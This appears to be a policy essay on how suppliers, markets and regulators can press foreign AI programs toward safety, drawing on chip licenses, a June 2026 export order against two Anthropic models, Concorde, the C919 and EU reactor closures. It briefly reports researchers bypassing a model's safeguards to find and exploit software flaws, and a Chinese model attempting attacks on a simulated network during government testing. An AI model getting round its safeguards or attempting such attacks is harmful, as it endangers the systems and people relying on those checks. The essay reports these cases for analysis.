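American licenses for the chips follow the same pattern. According to Verdict, a license the Commerce Department issued in December 2024 required Microsoft to keep certain people out of its Emirati facility, including those from countries under US arms embargoes. The New Arab's *Microsoft unveils $15.2 billion AI investments in UAE* reports that Microsoft described the terms of later licenses as "cybersecurity, national security, and other technology conditions."

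These terms protect against diversion, in which chips or models end up in China, and against espionage. They overlap with AI safety in one respect, because security that keeps out spies also keeps out criminals who would steal a model and remove its safeguards. But G42 could obey every published term and still train a model that deceives its users, or connect an untested one to a hospital. No published term requires a test for dangerous behavior or a report after an accident.

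G42 announced its own Frontier AI Safety Framework in February 2025, after signing a voluntary international pledge in Seoul the year before (The National, 2025). No American license is known to depend on the framework.

The United States got what it asked for. G42's chief executive said in December 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it couldn't work with both sides, and within months it had sold its shares in Chinese companies. If dependence on American chips could make a national champion change suppliers, it could probably also have made the company accept a safety test, but the United States seems not to have asked for one.

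Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, proposes a similar trade, in which countries that accepted more transparency and regular inspections would get better access to scarce resources, including advanced chips. He admits that these countries would have to give up some of the control over their AI that they are trying to gain.

### The June 2026 directive

The United States used a supplier's power much more abruptly in June 2026. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and a less restricted version of it, Claude Mythos 5, to selected partners for defensive security work. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12 Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to deny both models to every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for all users worldwide, including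 Americans.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model and that the company refused. Sacks thought the bypass was serious enough to produce a working cyber weapon. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that much weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same exploit.

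On June 26 the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day with an extra filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable future models and to report serious bypasses quickly. Commerce kept the right to bring the controls back if the company breaks its promises or circumstances change, according to Baran (2026) in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

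This clearly counts as leverage, because the record links one order to a withdrawal of more than two weeks and a redesigned safeguard. There is much less evidence that the order made anyone safer. Anthropic says that government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not legally required to (S&P Global, 2026). The government had published no standard that Anthropic could have met in advance.

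The legal basis was also uncertain. Export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, and the Commerce Department can impose a license requirement immediately by letter. But Rozenshtein notes that foreigners' use of software on American servers hasn't traditionally counted as an export. He describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

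An order cutting off foreign customers would do little to restrain the government's own programs, since a classified model at Los Alamos has no such customers.

### Whether using the power wears it out

Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost Fable without warning and usually had no claim under their contracts. France's president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might vanish overnight. Five days after the order, *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France* (Stanciuc, 2026) described AI sovereignty as the obsession at the G7 summit and a Paris technology fair.

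Woodward and Rogoyski argue that "coercion invites exit," and that repeated coercion speeds it up. Their closest parallel is satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and afterward could still deny the service in a crisis. Its allies paid for a second system, Galileo, largely because no American promise could rule out such a denial, and China built a third.

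Galileo offered its first services only in December 2016, so Europe depended on GPS long after deciding to leave it. Countries seeking independent AI may achieve it sooner for models than for chips. Foreign customers can already download capable Chinese models, and the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that some countries will turn to them. Replacing Nvidia is harder, although Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that more efficient algorithms, weak enforcement and a growing gray market are already undermining control through chips.

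The available figures can't show that the June order sped anything up. CNAS's data run only to June 2026, so most of the rise in projects without a foreign partner came before the order or had nothing to do with it. In February, CNAS's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) already described countries that wanted sovereign AI as a hedge against Washington. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, doubts that the order was aimed at Europe. It suggests that officials had a safety concern and used the only legal tool immediately available, which happened to be written in terms of foreigners.

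A supplier that cuts off customers over a minor problem will have fewer customers to influence when a serious one arises. Whatever those customers use instead may also be less safe. When British and American government testers examined the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026, its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks on a simulated network. If a country runs its own copy of an open-weight model, the supplier can't add a filter to it.

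### Concorde in New York

The treaty that kept British ministers paying for Concorde gave them no landing rights. The aircraft made sense only if it could fly to the United States, where American officials controlled the airports and the airspace.

In 1973 the US aviation regulator banned civilian flights over land at speeds that would send a sonic boom to the ground. The ban closed routes such as New York to Los Angeles to supersonic airliners. Pan American and TWA had given up their options to buy Concorde that January, before the ban took effect, and cost mattered to them at least as much as noise.

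The transportation secretary, William Coleman, approved a 16-month trial of Concorde in February 1976, with up to four flights a day to New York's Kennedy airport and two to Dulles, outside Washington. The federal government owned Dulles, and flights there began in May. Kennedy belonged to the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which banned Concorde in March while it studied the noise. People who lived near the runways had campaigned hard against the aircraft.

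British Airways and Air France sued, arguing that Concorde could meet the noise limit that applied to every other aircraft at Kennedy. In September 1977 a federal appeals court ruled that the Port Authority had taken unreasonably long to set a standard and was discriminating unfairly. The court left the authority free to adopt a noise rule that treated all aircraft alike. The Supreme Court declined to intervene, and passenger service began on November 22, 1977, about 20 months after the ban.

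The lever delayed the service and changed how the aircraft flew. Pilots leaving Kennedy turned soon after takeoff and cut power to keep the noise away from houses. In 1978 the aviation regulator exempted the Concordes already built from its noise limits, but barred their scheduled flights from US airports at night and required any later supersonic airliners to be quieter. Britain and France had stopped taking orders for new Concordes by then, so the last requirement, the strictest, affected almost nobody.

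### China's C919

The C919 is a narrow-body airliner that the state-owned company COMAC built to compete with the Boeing 737 and the Airbus A320. China's regulator certified it in September 2022, and it began carrying passengers in May 2023. To sell it in Europe or the United States, COMAC also needs European or American approval. The head of the EU's aviation safety agency, Florian Guillermet, said in April 2025 that certification would take another three to six years.

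COMAC had met this obstacle before with the ARJ21, an earlier and smaller jet. American officials spent several years observing how China certified it but never approved the aircraft itself.

The wait for a European certificate has kept the C919 out of Western markets but hasn't stopped the program. Chinese airlines and leasing companies, many of them state-owned, have ordered hundreds, and they don't need the certificate to fly the plane within China. There seems to be no public record of COMAC redesigning a part because a Western regulator insisted. It may have done so, since it wants the certificate and regulators seldom publish their exchanges with manufacturers.

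The demand for a Western certificate also weakens when other buyers accept a Chinese one. Vietnam changed its rules in 2025 to let its airlines operate Chinese-certified aircraft, and one airline soon leased the smaller jet.

A foreign supplier had a much faster effect. The C919's engines come from CFM, a joint venture of America's GE and France's Safran. In late May 2025 the US government suspended licenses for engine sales to COMAC, then restored them about five weeks later. The dispute was about trade, including China's limits on rare earth exports. China is developing its own engine, so this leverage may not last.

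### Reactors closed for EU membership

The European Union has the strongest record of using the prospect of membership to change a state program. In the 1990s, Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia wanted to join. All three ran Soviet-designed reactors that Western regulators thought would be too expensive to bring up to their standards. Lithuania's two, at Ignalina, were the same general type as Chernobyl's. The EU required a closing date for each reactor as a condition of membership.

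| Plant | Reactors | Closed | Country joined the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kozloduy, Bulgaria | Units 1 and 2 | December 31, 2002 | January 1, 2007 |
| Kozloduy, Bulgaria | Units 3 and 4 | December 31, 2006 | January 1, 2007 |
| Ignalina, Lithuania | Unit 1 | December 31, 2004 | May 1, 2004 |
| Ignalina, Lithuania | Unit 2 | December 31, 2009 | May 1, 2004 |
| Bohunice V1, Slovakia | Unit 1 | December 31, 2006 | May 1, 2004 |
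| Bohunice V1, Slovakia | Unit 2 | December 31, 2008 | May 1, 2004 |

All eight reactors closed on schedule, and the governments gave up a great deal. Ignalina produced about 70 percent of Lithuania's electricity in its last year. The reactors also reduced these countries' need for imported fuel, much of it Russian, so they had strategic as well as commercial value.

The EU helped pay for the closures. Its Court of Auditors estimated in 2016 that assistance to the three countries would reach €3.8 billion by 2020, for dismantling the plants and projects to replace or save energy. It put the full cost of dismantling at at least €5.7 billion, not counting the final disposal of the most dangerous waste.

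Four of the closures came after the country had joined the EU, which could then no longer refuse it entry. The accession treaty set the dates for these closures, so a government that missed one would have broken EU law and could have faced the Court of Justice.

Two governments came under pressure to miss the closure deadlines. In October 2008 nearly nine in ten Lithuanian voters in a referendum wanted to keep Ignalina running, though turnout was too low for the result to count. In January 2009 Russia stopped sending gas through Ukraine, and Slovakia's government decided to restart the reactor at Bohunice that it had closed less than two weeks earlier. The European Commission warned that a restart would break the treaty. Slovakia never restarted the reactor, probably in part because of this warning and in part because the gas began flowing again later that month.

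### Why the reactor conditions worked

An earlier attempt with a smaller reward had failed. In 1993 Western donors gave Bulgaria about €24 million for urgent safety improvements at Kozloduy, and Bulgaria agreed to close the four oldest reactors by the end of the 1990s if it could replace the power. It kept all four running past that date. When the EU offered membership, Bulgaria agreed to firm dates and met them.

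Armenia had a similar Soviet reactor, at Metsamor, but no prospect of joining the EU. The EU offered €100 million toward closing the reactor. Armenian officials thought replacing it would cost around €1 billion, and they have extended its life instead.

A simple inequality describes the choice. Let E be the value of entry to the state, M the money it receives, S what it loses by stopping the program, and v the chance that inspectors would catch it if it secretly carried on. A state that obeys gets E + M − S. One that cheats keeps its program and gets the reward only if nobody finds out, so it can expect (1 − v)(E + M). Obeying is better when

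v(E + M) > S

For Armenia, entry (E) was worth nothing, the money (M) €0.1 billion and the program (S) about €1 billion, so even perfect inspection could not have made the offer attractive. Suppose entry is worth €10 billion to another country, the money €1 billion and the program €5 billion. If inspectors are certain to catch a violation, the left side is €11 billion and the state obeys. If they would catch only two violations in five, the left side falls to €4.4 billion and the state cheats.

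Compliance was easy to check at the reactors because the demand was specific. Anyone connected to the grid can tell whether a large reactor is producing power. A demand that Kozloduy be "reasonably safe" would have led to years of argument about valves and emergency pumps.

The demand was also crude. Bulgaria spent heavily on units 3 and 4, and experts from EU countries who reviewed them in 2003 found that the operator had dealt with their earlier recommendations, but the closing date stayed the same. The EU got the reactors closed, but that doesn't prove that closing all eight was the best use of the money.

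These three countries also negotiated with the same organization in the same years, so they count as fewer than three independent tests. Very few rewards are worth as much to a government as EU membership.

### Access to Europe's market for AI

The nearest AI equivalent is permission to sell in the EU, which the Commission can now restrict for general-purpose models. National authorities had already shown that the threat can work. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The service returned four weeks later with an age check, clearer privacy information and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. These changes addressed privacy more than safety.

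DeepSeek was less cooperative. When the same authority questioned it in January 2025, it replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. A year later, Italy's competition authority closed a separate case after DeepSeek agreed to warn users more clearly that its answers could be false. A Chinese developer will therefore make at least an easy concession to a foreign regulator.

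A developer can also decide to stay out of a market. Meta withheld some of its models from the EU in 2024, saying that the rules were too unpredictable. The value of access to a market depends on how much the developer sells there. If 15 percent of Anthropic's $1.3 billion in weekly sales came from the EU (an invented share), a four-week ban would cost it about $780 million in sales.

### Talks between the United States and China

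No third country could offer the United States or China a reward as large as EU membership was to Lithuania, so the two are left to bargain with each other. In September 2026, the US announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents, Axios reported. Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails," and China said in its account that AI should stay under human control, according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

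US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November 2026 that no written statement from the talks included this. The two countries had put a narrower promise in writing two years earlier, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

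These promises don't require either country to delay a specific system or pass a specific test, and neither side has announced inspections or a penalty. An incident channel won't slow a program down by itself, but it could still be useful, because a government that learned of another country's accident could check its own systems for the same fault.

The Chinese and American governments also mean different things by safety. A participant in unofficial talks writes in Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* that Chinese officials and companies mainly care about practical matters, such as American chip restrictions and the rules for registering models and controlling their content. American officials worry more about what China might do with American models. Tech Policy Press reports that they restricted access partly because they suspected that Chinese users might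 use the models against US infrastructure.

Chips are the most obvious reward the United States could offer, and Chinese developers want them. But Washington restricts chips to keep China behind, so each one it traded for a safety commitment would weaken that policy. A supplier has the most leverage over a customer that depends on it and expects to keep buying, and Washington can't threaten to withhold chips that China already does without.

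### Programs that want nothing from abroad

A model built only for a country's own army or ministries doesn't need a foreign sales permit. The EU AI Act also exempts purely military systems. Foreigners usually can't test such a model and may not know it exists, so v in the inequality is close to zero, as is E.

An AI program funded for strategic return may still need foreign chips even if it doesn't need foreign customers, so control over chip supply gives more leverage than control over market access. Like a funder that pays in stages, a chip supplier could deliver in quarterly batches and ask for safety test results before each one. Checking the results would be harder, because few armies would let a foreign inspector watch their models being tested. The supplier would probably have to accept a test run by someone with a security clearance from the program's own country.

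Even the United States depends on foreign suppliers. Its most advanced chips come largely from Taiwan, and the machines that print them come from the Dutch company ASML. The Taiwanese or Dutch government could in theory use this dependence to demand safety tests at American laboratories, but both have more to fear from a dispute than the United States does, because Taiwan relies on American weapons and ASML's machines contain American parts. China is in a different position because it has already lost access to ASML's best machines and has been building replacements for years.

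Foreigners therefore have the least leverage over the countries that most need an outside check. A small state that buys its chips from Nvidia and hopes to sell to Europe has good reason to accept a foreign safety demand, but its models are the least likely to be at the frontier.

### Safety or commercial rivalry

A state that receives a foreign safety demand will suspect that a competitor wrote it. The suspicion is sometimes right. Nobody claimed that the C919's engines had become dangerous in May 2025, and the terms on G42's chips are openly meant to keep technology from China. Other cases are harder to judge because the same demand can serve both safety and competition.

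In 1970, the US government proposed banning supersonic flight over land because of the sonic boom. It was still paying Boeing to develop a supersonic airliner, which the ban would also have restricted. This counts against the view of Concorde's British and French supporters that Americans were punishing a rival after failing to build their own supersonic airliner, at least as an explanation for the ban. Opposition to Concorde in New York came mostly from residents, who had nothing to gain from Boeing's sales. But in June 2025, after an American startup called Boom had begun developing a supersonic airliner, President Trump ordered the regulator to repeal the ban. Boom says it can fly faster than sound without the noise reaching the ground, so the repeal may have a good technical reason as well as a commercial one.

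Suspicion of a foreign regulator can also be unfair. China was right to ground Boeing's 737 MAX on March 11, 2019, a day after its second fatal crash and two days before the United States did. Chinese airlines didn't fly passengers on the aircraft again until January 2023, more than two years after American regulators cleared it, and relations between the two countries were poor throughout. Caution and rivalry could each explain part of the delay.

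Outside judges can help separate the two. The court in the Concorde case asked whether New York applied the same noise limit to everyone and whether it had taken a reasonable time to decide. World Trade Organization judges examined Europe's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones in a similar way, and ruled in 1998 that the EU hadn't based it on a proper risk assessment. The EU kept the ban and accepted American tariffs in return, so a ruling may not settle the matter when a government feels strongly. Trade rules also make exceptions for national security, which both sides would probably invoke over AI.

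The June 2026 directive would do badly on the New York court's questions, even though its target was American. The government had published no standard, and Rozenshtein reports that it had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities.

A champion's home government can also retaliate. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. A Brussels regulator with good safety reasons to stop an American model may therefore have to persuade European carmakers that stopping it is worth a trade war.

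Testing by several countries would make a safety demand harder to dismiss as a trick. Britain and the United States examined Kimi K3 together, but Beijing has little reason to trust a verdict on a Chinese model from its main rival and one of that rival's closest allies. Lithuania had less reason to distrust the demand that it close its reactors, because Western countries had no competing power stations there to protect and Lithuanians had seen what happened at Chernobyl.
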